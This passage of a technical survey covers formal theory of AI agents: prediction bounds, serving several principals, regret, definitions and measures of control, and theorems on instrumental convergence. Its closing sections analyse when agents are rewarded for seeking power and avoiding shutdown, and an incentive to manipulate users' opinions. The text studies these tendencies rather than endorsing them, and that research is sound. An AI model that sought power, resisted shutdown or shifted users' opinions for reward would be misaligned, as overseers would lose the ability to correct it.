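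Mixture dominance limits the number of prediction errors. Suppose the data are a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, and one component with a prior weight of 1/8 predicts this sequence with certainty. The mixture then always gives the sequence so far a probability of at least 1/8. If we predict whichever symbol the mixture rates as more likely, each error means that the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Four errors would bring it down to 1/16 or less, so we can make at most three, however long the sequence is.

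If the data are random, even a predictor that knows the true distribution makes errors, so the limit applies to the additional errors the mixture makes. With the same weight of 1/8, a bound in Leike's thesis implies that if the informed predictor makes 100 errors on average, the mixture makes at most about 45 more. If the informed predictor makes 10,000, the mixture makes at most about 412 more, or 4%.

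These guarantees require the true distribution to be in the class, or close to something in it. For any fixed predictor, one can construct a sequence whose next symbol is always the one the predictor rates as less likely. The guarantees also cover only what the agent observes. An agent with a dogmatic prior uses a mixture that dominates every environment in its class, so it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly, but it may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Accurate predictions are therefore compatible with a very poor policy, and an agent's good record of prediction is weak evidence about the safety of actions it has never tried.

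### One agent, several principals

The weights in a mixture can also be attached to people. Critch and Russell consider an agent that acts for several principals, who might be individuals, companies or states. Each principal has their own utility function and beliefs about how the world works, and uses both to evaluate the agent's policy. The principals' expected utilities then serve as the objectives in the test for Pareto optimality.

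In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which works like a bet on the colour.

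A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's expected utilities fixed weights cannot match this result. Critch and Russell prove that under a Pareto-optimal policy, a principal's priority at any time is proportional to

initial weight × the probability that the principal's prior gave to the observations so far, given the agent's actions.

The agent therefore shifts priority towards the principal whose prior better predicted its observations. With equal initial weights, seeing a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, giving Alice the whole red cake would score 18, still less than 20, and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour.

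The proof treats the choice of principal as a hidden fact about the environment, as if a weighted coin had decided whether Alice's or Bob's description of the world is the real one. A Pareto-optimal policy is an optimal policy for this combined problem, and the priority given to each principal shifts as Bayes' rule updates the coin's probabilities with each observation. If the principals share the same beliefs, every observation is equally likely under both descriptions, so the weights stay fixed, as in an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

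Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. If Alice gives each day's observation a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.5, the ratio of her priority to his is about 6:1 after ten days and 237:1 after thirty. An agent that served both equally at the start would by then give Bob's interests almost no weight because he predicted less well, whatever the quality of his goals.

Whether this is good for the principals depends on whose beliefs we use. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, while always splitting gives each of them 20. Splitting then dominates the policy they both preferred. Critch and Russell hope that such agreements will make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive than racing to build separate ones, but they note that the principals must still be willing to honour the agreement after the bets are settled.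 Their model describes how the agent divides its efforts under a policy that the principals have already accepted, and gives neither of them a way to object, correct the agent or stop it later.

### Regret and asymptotic optimality

Since Pareto optimality depends so heavily on the class of environments, theorists have looked for criteria that compare a policy with the best one for the real environment. Regret is the agent's shortfall over the first m steps:

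regret = highest expected total reward over m steps − the agent's expected total reward over m steps.

Researchers don't expect zero regret from an agent that has to learn. They usually aim for regret that grows more slowly than m, so that the average shortfall per step approaches zero. If regret grows like the square root of m, for example, it might be 100 after 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. A bound like this would support the claim that the agent's mistakes reduce its average reward only slightly in the long run.

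In general environments no policy can guarantee this, because some mistakes are permanent. Leike gives the example of an agent that must choose between actions A and B on its first step. In one environment, A leads to a reward of 1 forever and B to 0 forever, and in a second environment the results are reversed. Whichever action the agent chooses, its regret is m in one of the two environments. Tossing a coin gives it an expected regret of m/2 in both, which still grows in proportion to m.

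Leike shows that regret can grow more slowly than m if the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes and the discounting meets certain conditions. Recovery means that an agent that has behaved badly for a long time can still obtain most of the remaining value by switching to the best policy. The eight-state example does not allow recovery when only Right A gives a reward, because the first move from Start is permanent. This assumption is the weak point in a safety argument, because someone must show by other means that the agent cannot do anything irreversible, and that is often the question in dispute in arguments about catastrophic harm.

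Asymptotic optimality requires that the agent's value approach the best value attainable from its current situation. Hutter showed a related result for average reward. If some policy approaches the optimal average in every environment of a class, then the policy that is optimal for the Bayesian mixture does too. Such a policy exists for ergodic MDPs, in which the agent keeps returning to every state, but not for the class of all computable environments.

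A Bayesian agent need not be asymptotically optimal in that larger class either. Leike describes a result by Laurent Orseau in which the agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, and so misses a better option that opens up later. Thompson sampling, one of several methods that explore more, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected gap between this method's value and the best attainable value approaches zero in every environment in a countable class.

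Such a proof could support a claim that the agent will eventually become competent at earning its reward, but not a claim about when. A stronger criterion, "probably approximately correct" learning, would give a time after which the agent is close to optimal with a given probability, but Leike thinks concrete results of this kind are likely impossible for very large classes.

Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, another agent with a form of asymptotic optimality, must sometimes explore by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even become asymptotically optimal by falling into a trap. Suppose that only Right A gives a reward and the agent enters the left room by mistake. Every policy earns 0 from there, so the agent is already achieving the best attainable value, even though its regret grows by about 1 with every further step. The mistake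 therefore counts towards a regret bound but is compatible with asymptotic optimality, and neither guarantee would prevent the agent from making it.

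## What does it mean for an agent to control part of its environment?

An agent that has entered the left room by mistake still chooses its moves, but it has lost control over part of its environment because it can never get back to Right A. Theorists define control in terms of the states an agent can reach, the outcomes it can guarantee or exclude, the information its actions carry, or the reasons its reward gives it to influence something. All of these definitions apply even to a door that an agent can try to open or shut, but with small changes to the door, they lead to different conclusions about whether the agent controls it.

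### Reaching a state and staying there

In control engineering, one state is reachable from another if some policy can bring the system from the second to the first. In the eight-state example, the agent can reach every other state from Start, but from Right door it can reach only Right A and Right B.

If moves can fail, we must define reachability with a probability and a deadline. Suppose the door is shut, and each attempt to open it works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it shut. The agent can open the door within one step with probability 0.9, within two steps with probability 0.99, and within three with probability 0.999. With unlimited time the probability is 1, but the agent cannot guarantee that the door will be open by any particular step.

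Keeping a system in a safe set of states is a separate requirement, because an agent may reach a state where it cannot stay, such as Left pass. For example, a heavy door can be open, closing or shut. If the door is open, the agent can hold it open or let go, which starts it closing. A closing door is shut at the next step, whatever the agent does. If the door is shut, the agent can push it open or leave it shut. Let the safe set be "not shut", which contains the open and closing states.

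To find the states from which the agent can stay safe, we start with the whole safe set and delete every state from which no action is certain to keep the system inside what remains. We repeat this until there is nothing left to delete. The first round deletes the closing state because, although the door is not yet shut, the agent can no longer prevent it from shutting. The open state stays because the agent can hold the door. If a gust can tear the door out of the agent's grip with a probability of 1% per step, the procedure deletes the open state too, and the chance of holding the door for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

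Moving vehicles have the same problem, because a drone flying fast towards a wall may already be unable to avoid a crash. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) compare the set of states a vehicle can reach within a fixed time with the smaller set it can reach without a collision. They train drones with a reward for approaching a target, multiplied by the logarithm of the collision-free set's scaled volume. In simulation, a drone trained on the ordinary reward succeeded on 82% of 100 maps. The most cautious drone trained with the new reward succeeded on 99%, but took about 16% longer to clear the obstacle. The new reward improved the average success rate but does not guarantee safety, and Daubt and Redder did not compare their method with those that force the controller to stay inside a safe set.

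If control is defined as reachability, an agent can count as controlling something it does not affect. For example, if the door opens by itself every morning, the open state is reachable under every policy, including one that does nothing.

### Ensuring and preventing

One way to rule this out is to require that the agent could also have excluded the outcome. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, represents a situation as a table with one row for each of the agent's options and one column for each state of the environment. Each entry is the world that results. Formally, a Cartesian frame is a set of options A, a set of environment states E, and a rule that assigns a world a·e to each pair. For a set of worlds S:

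- The agent can ensure S if it has an option a such that a·e is in S for every e.
- The agent can prevent S if it has an option a such that a·e is outside S for every e.
- The agent controls S if it can do both.

Suppose that the door always obeys the agent, and that a neighbour may be out or at home:

| | Neighbour out | Neighbour at home |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | open, out | open, home |
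| Shut the door | shut, out | shut, home |

These four worlds form 16 possible sets. The agent can ensure the seven sets that contain a whole row and prevent the seven that leave out a whole row. It controls only "the door is open" and "the door is shut", because these are the only sets it can both ensure and prevent. It can neither ensure nor prevent "the neighbour is out", because each row contains one world where that is true and one where it is false. The agent can ensure "the door is open or the neighbour is out" by opening the door, but it does not control this set because it cannot prevent it. The neighbour may be out even if the door is shut.

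Now suppose that a neighbour who is at home always pushes the door shut, and that we record only the state of the door:

| | Neighbour out | Neighbour at home |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | open | shut |
| Shut the door | shut | shut |

The agent can still ensure that the door is shut but cannot ensure that it is open, so it controls neither outcome. Because the table contains no probabilities, the result is the same whether the neighbour is at home every day or one day in a thousand.

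An agent that can already guarantee an outcome gains control over it by becoming able to prevent it as well. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. She rates the seaside road 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway 5 in any weather. She can ensure a 5 by taking the highway, but she cannot prevent it, because the seaside road also gives 5 if it is cloudy. If she then discovers a country road that gives 6 in any weather, she can prevent the 5 by taking it, so she now controls that outcome.

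Commitment has the opposite effect. Garrabrant and colleagues model a committed agent as one with fewer options. An agent that has irrevocably committed to opening a reliable door can ensure that the door is open but no longer has control over it.

The framework also covers agents who act together. If a door has two locks and two people each hold the key to one, either person can keep the door shut by refusing to turn their key, but neither can ensure that it opens. Together they can do both. So a group of agents may control an outcome even when no single agent does.

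Much depends on what we count as an option. Take a door with an unmarked handle, which may be normal or reversed:

| | Normal handle | Reversed handle |
|---|---|---|
| Push | open | shut |
| Pull | shut | open |

An agent that must choose blindly cannot control whether the door opens. If it can inspect the handle first, it can follow the rule "push if normal, pull if reversed", which ensures the door opens, or the opposite rule, which ensures it stays closed. Garrabrant gives a matching definition for the agent's inputs, in which a fact is observable if the agent can carry out every policy that depends on it. Control over the door therefore depends on what the agent can observe as well as what it can do.

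### Ensuring an outcome without a dominated strategy

Whether an agent can ensure an outcome does not depend on its preferences. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) builds on a logic for stating what a group of agents can guarantee. For example, the logic can express that an agent has a strategy for having a door open at the next step, for keeping it open always, or for keeping it shut until a visitor arrives. The paper adds preferences to this logic, along with statements that an agent has a rational strategy for an outcome, meaning one that none of the agent's other strategies dominates.

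Dominance here is stricter than the usual kind. One strategy dominates another only if its result is strictly better whatever the other agents do, so a bad strategy is not dominated by an alternative that it ties with in even one case. An agent can avoid dominated strategies without predicting what the others will do, because it only has to rule out strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative.

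In one example, two vehicles approach a crossing. Each can move or wait, and they collide if both move at once. Both would rather cross than not, and rank a collision last. A vehicle can rationally avoid a collision at the next step by waiting. But it has no rational strategy that ensures it will ever cross, because the other vehicle might move at the same moment. Once the other has crossed, moving dominates waiting forever.

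If a door is reliable and the agent prefers it open, shutting the door is worse whatever the neighbour does, so it is dominated. Under the definition, the agent can therefore rationally ensure that the door is open but not that it is shut, even though the agent is able to shut it.

If the neighbour may push the door shut, opening and shutting it tie whenever the neighbour is at home. Opening then no longer strictly dominates shutting, so the agent can rationally ensure that the door is shut. Under the usual definition of dominance, opening would still dominate shutting.

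So a proof that an agent cannot rationally ensure some harmful outcome depends on describing the agent's preferences correctly. If the agent comes to prefer the door shut, the proof fails, even though the door and the agent's abilities are the same.

### How much control, in bits

The neighbour who is at home one day in a thousand suggests a need for a measure that comes in degrees. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in 2005 under the name of empowerment. They treat the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observation as the message received. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, restate the formula for n steps as

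empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation Oₙ. For a single action A it is

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) p(o|a) log₂ [ p(o|a) / p(o) ].

The largest possible mutual information is the channel's capacity.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can reliably open and shut two doors can produce four combinations, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With only one such door, its empowerment is 1 bit.

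In the eight-state example, with the state as the observation, an agent at Start has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits over the next step and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits over two steps. An agent in Off has 0 bits over any number of steps. An agent in Left pass has 0 bits over one step and 1 bit over two.

For a less reliable door, suppose that each action fails 10% of the time, and that a failure produces the opposite of what the agent tried to do. By symmetry, the best distribution is to try opening and shutting equally often. An observer then starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the door. Knowing the action leaves an uncertainty of

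−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits,

so the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate removes almost half the capacity.

The capacity also depends on what happens when an action fails. If the door starts shut and a failed action leaves it as it was, the agent can keep it shut with certainty or open it with 90% probability. The capacity is then 0.76 bits, rising to 0.96 bits if the agent may try twice. If a failed action instead produces the opposite result, a second attempt adds nothing, because the final state depends only on the last action.

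The formula doesn't measure whether the agent gets what it tries for. A door that 90% of the time does the opposite of what the agent tries also gives 0.53 bits, because an agent that knew this could try the reverse. Capacity falls to zero when the door does the opposite half the time.

If an agent could set a door to any exact angle, it could encode a number with unlimited digits in the angle, and its empowerment would be infinite. For continuous systems, Daubt and Redder therefore use the logarithm of the reachable set's volume. A door that can swing through 90 degrees scores log₂ 90 = 6.49, and one that jams after 10 degrees scores 3.32. Changing the unit of angle changes both scores but leaves their difference at 3.17.

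The result also depends on which variables we include. If the door is jammed but the agent can move its arm to any of eight positions and observe the arm, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment but no influence on the door. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. They counted only the agent's inventory and left out its health, because control over health includes the ability to lower it. With this choice, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

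More bits do not necessarily mean more useful control. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that in environments with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a minimum for how well an agent starting there can adapt to an unknown reward, provided that the possible rewards favour no direction over another. Without this condition, a highly empowered state may be of no help at all. For example, an agent that can turn a doorknob to 1,000 positions has about 10 bits, but if the knob isn't connected to the latch and only an open door earns reward, those bits are worthless to it. (POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues use, is based on attainable reward instead of information.)

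### Control that an agent could use and control that it does use

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do from a given state. Researchers now call this potential empowerment. Effective empowerment, which some call actual empowerment, is the information that a particular set of policies actually conveys. Ji, Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. A mountain peak has high potential empowerment because the hiker could walk down any of many trails from there. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there has sought potential empowerment, while one who keeps walking down different trails has effective empowerment.

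Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's skill and a later state, when the skill is selected uniformly at random from a repertoire of policies. Suppose the repertoire contains ten skills and the door is reliable. If five skills leave the door open and five leave it shut, the effective empowerment over the door's final state is 1 bit. If nine leave it open and one leaves it shut, it is 0.47 bits, and if all ten leave it open, it is 0. The potential empowerment is 1 bit in every case.

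An agent with a settled goal can therefore have high potential empowerment but low effective empowerment. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a footballer in front of an open goal. The player could send the ball almost anywhere, but has only one choice given the wish to score. Similarly, if an AI system always opens the door, its low effective empowerment is not evidence that it cannot shut it.

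The skills also change what an agent can do, because they can respond to events. In the original formula, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. At the door with the unmarked handle, if normal and reversed are equally likely, every fixed sequence of two moves leaves the door open half the time, so the empowerment is 0 bits. An agent using skills can instead push once, see whether the door opened, and then choose the second move that gives the result it wants. With the two skills "end with the door open" and "end with the door shut", its empowerment over the door's final state is 1 bit.

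### Control that an agent has and control that it believes it has

The probabilities p(o|a) in the formula can be those of the real environment or those the agent believes. Wilson and colleagues call the first objective empowerment and the second subjective empowerment. If a door opens on a timer and the agent wrongly believes that its button controls the door, it has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and 0 bits of objective empowerment. An agent that has never discovered a working button has 0 bits of subjective empowerment and 1 bit of objective empowerment.

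The main example is a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, left and right each give an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two options it can tell apart, which gives it 1 bit of control. It can't leave an arm after entering it, so it has 0 bits there. After it visits the cue, its three actions have three different, predictable results, which gives it log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

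Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment. They set the agent's beliefs about its actions to the true probabilities, so the subjective and objective figures coincide. But these probabilities are averages over both placements of the cheese. If we fix the cheese in the left arm, the three actions have three different results, and the capacity is 1.58 bits before the agent has learned anything. On this reading, the cue lets the agent predict the results of its actions, and so choose between them for a purpose, but does not change what those actions would do.

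A safety assessment depends on whether the evaluator measured subjective or objective empowerment. An agent with little subjective empowerment may be harmless only until it learns how the door works, and its objective empowerment could be high the whole time.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Influence also runs from the environment to the agent. Abel and colleagues use the same tools to define plasticity, which is how much an agent can be influenced by its observations. Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable because it does not distinguish the two directions. Suppose visitors knock at random and an agent opens the door after every knock. The knocks and openings are strongly related, but the agent has no influence over the knocks.

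They start from directed information, which measures influence step by step:

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the X sequence so far gives about the next Y, beyond what the earlier Ys gave. Empowerment is the formula's maximum over the available agents, with actions as X and observations as Y. Plasticity is its maximum over a set of environments, with observations as X and actions as Y. Abel and colleagues generalise the formula to any two stretches of time.

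Their first result is that an agent's plasticity is equal to the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment is equal to the environment's plasticity. This follows because they define both the agent and the environment as rules that produce the next symbol from the history, so swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. If the environment is a second agent, as in a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's plasticity is equal to Bob's empowerment.

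Their second result is a limit on the sum of the two. For a particular agent and environment over the same stretch of time,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m,

where m is roughly the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller. The reason is that the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the total information the two sequences share, and this total cannot exceed what either sequence can hold. With two actions and two observations, m is about 1 bit per step. If knocks come half the time and the agent answers each one, its plasticity uses up the whole bit, and its empowerment over the knocks is 0.

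In another example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end, a coin toss sets the light and the lever does nothing, so the mouse learns a new fact at every step but has no influence. At the right end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from watching it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some influence over the light and learns something from watching it. The limit on having both influence and learning applies only within a single stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between periods of each.

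Under this definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, even one that checks the door before each move, because its past actions determine what it will see. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead.

Plasticity is also not the same as obedience. An agent that shuts the door whenever a person asks it to open the door, and opens it whenever asked to shut it, has the same plasticity as an agent that does what it is told.

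### Having a reason to control something

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to define when an agent would benefit from its influence over something. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility, and nodes for other variables. Arrows show which variables directly affect which.

Suppose that an agent decides whether to open a door, and earns 1 if a visitor comes in and 0 otherwise. The visitor can come in only if the door is open. Opening the door also makes it creak. The diagram has two branches:

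- decision → door → visitor comes in → utility
- decision → creak

The definition relies on a thought experiment. Let the agent follow an optimal policy. Then change a single variable X to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen a different action d, and leave the agent's real decision as it was. Write U for the utility without this change and U(X as under d) for the utility with it. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a given situation if, for every optimal policy, some action d makes

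E[U(X as under d)] ≠ E[U].

In the example, the optimal policy opens the door and earns a utility of 1. If we set the door to the state it would have had under the decision to shut it, the visitor stays outside and the utility falls to 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the door. If we silence the creak in the same way, the visitor still comes in and the utility stays at 1, so the agent has no such incentive on the creak, even though it controls the creak as reliably as the door.

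The graphical test uses only the arrows in the diagram. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. Given such a path, at least some choices of probabilities and rewards create the incentive, but none can without it. The test can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one. For example, when the handle is equally likely to be normal or reversed, a path leads from the decision through the door to the utility, but the agent has no incentive to control the door. It must choose without knowing which kind of handle it has, so it expects a utility of 0.5 whether the door is in the state that pushing would produce or the state that pulling would produce.

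An agent may also benefit from control it doesn't have. If the door is jammed, the agent would gain from being able to open it, but no arrow runs from its decision to the door. Everitt and colleagues call this benefit the value of control and distinguish it from an instrumental control incentive, which requires both the ability to control something and a benefit from doing so.

They apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. If the designers instead reward the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, the path through the changed opinions disappears. The system may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, but it no longer gains anything from doing so. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the user's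 decision to stop talking lies on the same kind of path, because it ends the conversation that earns the reward.

Such an argument depends on an accurate diagram, because a missing arrow can hide an incentive. The definition describes optimal policies, which a trained agent may not have learned.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the definitions to several doors. The agent makes one move and does not know in advance whether it will work. Unless stated otherwise, the agent earns a reward if the door ends up open.

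| Case | Reachable states | Controls "the door is open"? | Empowerment over the door | Incentive to control the door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable door | open, shut | yes | 1 bit | yes |
| Reliable door, reward depends only on a lamp elsewhere | open, shut | yes | 1 bit | no |
| Door does the opposite 10% of the time | open, shut | no | 0.53 bits | yes |
| Unmarked handle, normal or reversed with equal chances | open, shut | no | 0 bits | no |
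| Door opens whatever the agent does | open | no | 0 bits | no |

The door that fails 10% of the time shows the difference between guaranteeing an outcome and influencing it. Garrabrant's definition considers the worst case, so even one failure in a million removes the agent's control, although the agent's empowerment is still 0.99998 bits. The worst case is the better guide if an opponent can choose when the door fails. If failures are random and rare, an agent with no controllable sets could still determine almost everything that happens.

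Conversely, an agent has at least 1 bit of empowerment if it controls some set of outcomes and can observe whether the result falls in it. One of its options always puts the result in the set and another always keeps it out, so choosing between them at random conveys 1 bit.

The time allowed can change the results as much as the choice of definition. When the heavy door is already closing, the agent has no control over it at the next step, because it will shut whatever the agent does. Over two steps, the agent can ensure that the door is open by pushing or prevent this by waiting, which gives it 1 bit of control. The agent could therefore have full control over the door's position after two steps and still be unable to stop it from shutting on someone's hand at the first.

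The reliable doors in the first two rows differ only in the reward, but rational capability and incentives give opposite results for them. The agent that earns a reward for an open door has an incentive to control the door, but it can rationally ensure only that the door is open, because shutting it is dominated. The agent that earns its reward from the lamp has no incentive to control the door, but it can rationally ensure either outcome, because it is indifferent between them and so neither option is dominated. An evaluator who looked only for incentives would miss that this second agent has the same power over the door as the first, and that a change of reward would be enough to give it a reason to use that power.

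## Do most goals reward an agent for gaining control?

The door examples show only that some rewards give an agent a reason to seek control. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim that some means, such as staying in operation, are useful for most final goals. If this is true, we can predict that an agent will seek those means even if we don't know its goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power to the list.

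The theorems on instrumental convergence concern averages or counts over possible goals, in environments with a particular structure, and the counts vary greatly with how one describes the environment. *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further than these theorems when it calls instrumental convergence a "central empirical-theoretical result" and applies it to sufficiently capable goal-directed agents, whatever their final goal.

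### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s) for a reward function R measures how well an agent in state s could achieve the goal R. Averaging this value over many reward functions measures how well the agent could do at goals in general. With two adjustments, their formula is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

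where E is the average over a stated distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The discounts on the remaining steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the first factor divides by this sum. The result is an average reward per future step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

In the eight-state example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let γ = 0.9. An agent in Off collects the reward of Off at every future step, so its POWER is 0.5. An agent in Right A can stay there or move permanently to Right B, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. An agent in Left rest can also stay, but if Left pass has the higher reward, it can collect that reward only every second step. Its POWER is (2/3 + 0.9/2)/1.9 ≈ 0.59.

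An agent with no choices therefore scores 0.5, not 0. At the other extreme, an agent that could reach any of the eight states in one step and stay there would score 8/9, or about 0.89.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. At Start, going right seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than entering Off. This is a weak sense of "power-seeking", because the action only has to leave the agent more options than the alternative would. Moves that the agent can immediately reverse hardly change its POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that, when rewards are between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. For Left rest and Left pass, the limit is 0.1 and the actual difference is 0.009.

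### POWER and empowerment

Both POWER and empowerment, the information measure from the previous section, give Off the lowest score, but they rank other states differently:

| State | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Empowerment over one step | Empowerment over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Left pass | 0.58 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Left rest | 0.59 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Right A | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

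Left rest and Right A have the same empowerment over any number of steps, because from either one the agent can choose which of two states it will be in after those steps. Their POWER differs because the agent cannot stay in Left pass.

In a case similar to one from Turner and colleagues, an agent enters one of two rooms on the first floor of a building and then one of two rooms on the second. In one building the first choice fixes the second, and in another the agent chooses freely each time. Its empowerment over its location at either step is 1 bit in both buildings. Its POWER is higher in the building where it chooses freely, because it can pick the better room on each floor. Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment to cover such cases, for instance by measuring information about the whole sequence of states.

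Unlike empowerment, POWER requires a distribution over reward functions. If the distribution assigns probability 1 to only Off giving a reward, Off has a POWER of 1 and Right A has a POWER of 0.

The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. But it would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies an agent actually knows. Suppose that one junction has two exits that are easy to find, and another has three exits, two of which are hidden among a huge number of useless actions. With random final rewards and γ close to 1, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 at the first junction and 3/4 at the second. An agent that cannot find the hidden exits has 2/3 at the first and only 1/2 at the second, so it gains more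 by going to the first.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues wanted a claim about most goals that does not depend on choosing one distribution, so they rearranged rewards. In the example, a reward function is a list of eight numbers, one for each state. A permutation assigns the same numbers to the states in a different order, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made from it this way.

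They then count within each orbit. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with going left, if every orbit has at least as many members for which only going right is optimal as members for which only going left is. Ties do not count, and an even split is enough. (They also apply the definition to whole distributions of reward functions.)

The proof for the two rooms runs as follows:

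1. Pair Left door with Right door, Left rest with Right A, and Left pass with Right B.
2. Under this pairing, every route through the left room corresponds to a route through the right room. The right room also has routes with no partner, such as staying in Right B. In the terms of the theorem, the right-hand set of visit distributions contains a copy of the left-hand set.
3. Take any reward function for which going left is strictly better than going right, and swap the rewards of the paired states. The best left-hand route becomes a right-hand route with the same value, and the remaining left-hand routes have the lower values of their former partners. Going right is now strictly better.
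4. Making the same swap again restores the original, so two different reward functions that favour left never turn into the same one that favours right. Each orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour right.

This argument works at every discount rate, and a similar one shows that Right A has at least as much POWER as Left rest for most distributions. But the majority can be narrow. Suppose two states give a reward of 1 and the other six give 0, which can happen in 28 ways. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, the right room is better in 11 of these cases, the left is better in 9, and they tie in 8. If only one state gives a reward, each room is better in two of the eight cases.

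### How often shutdown is the best choice

The proof does not carry over to Off at every discount rate, because the agent reaches Off directly but has to pass through a door to reach either room. There are 28 ways to give six states a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, seven of these make shutdown optimal but not going right, and six make going right optimal but not shutdown.

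Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by considering agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited time. Rewards earned before the agent settles into a state or cycle then don't affect the average. If shutdown is the unique best choice for such an agent, swapping the rewards of Off and Right A makes staying in Right A best, and swapping those of Off and Right B makes staying in Right B best. Swapping those of Off and Left rest makes going left best, either to stay in Left rest or to alternate between Left rest and Left pass. The three swaps never produce the same reward function, so for every member of an orbit that favours shutdown, at least three favour staying on. Shutdown is therefore the unique best choice for at most a quarter of the reward functions in any orbit.

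With independent uniform rewards, one can calculate the exact proportion. Let x be the reward of Off. The probability that both states in the right room have lower rewards is x². The best average in the left room is the larger of two numbers: the reward of Left rest, and the mean of the rewards of Left rest and Left pass. The probability that this best average is below x is

G(x) = 1.5x² for x up to 1/2, and G(x) = 2x − 1/2 − x²/2 above that.

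The probability that shutdown is best is then

∫₀¹ x² G(x) dx = 113/480,

or about 23.5%. Going right is best 47.1% of the time and going left 29.4%.

By symmetry, staying in Right A is also best exactly 23.5% of the time. So the model doesn't make shutdown especially unattractive. Shutdown is one of several states where the agent can stay forever, and for each of them, one of the others is usually better. Turner and colleagues make a related point about a robot that could stand idle in the middle of a room. Their result implies that the robot will tend not to stay there forever, although it may well pass through that spot. Shutdown differs only in that the agent can't leave, so an agent that prefers to end up elsewhere must avoid it altogether. They apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, with its usual score removed. Moving towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state,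 while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available.

### Limits that the theorem's own paper admits

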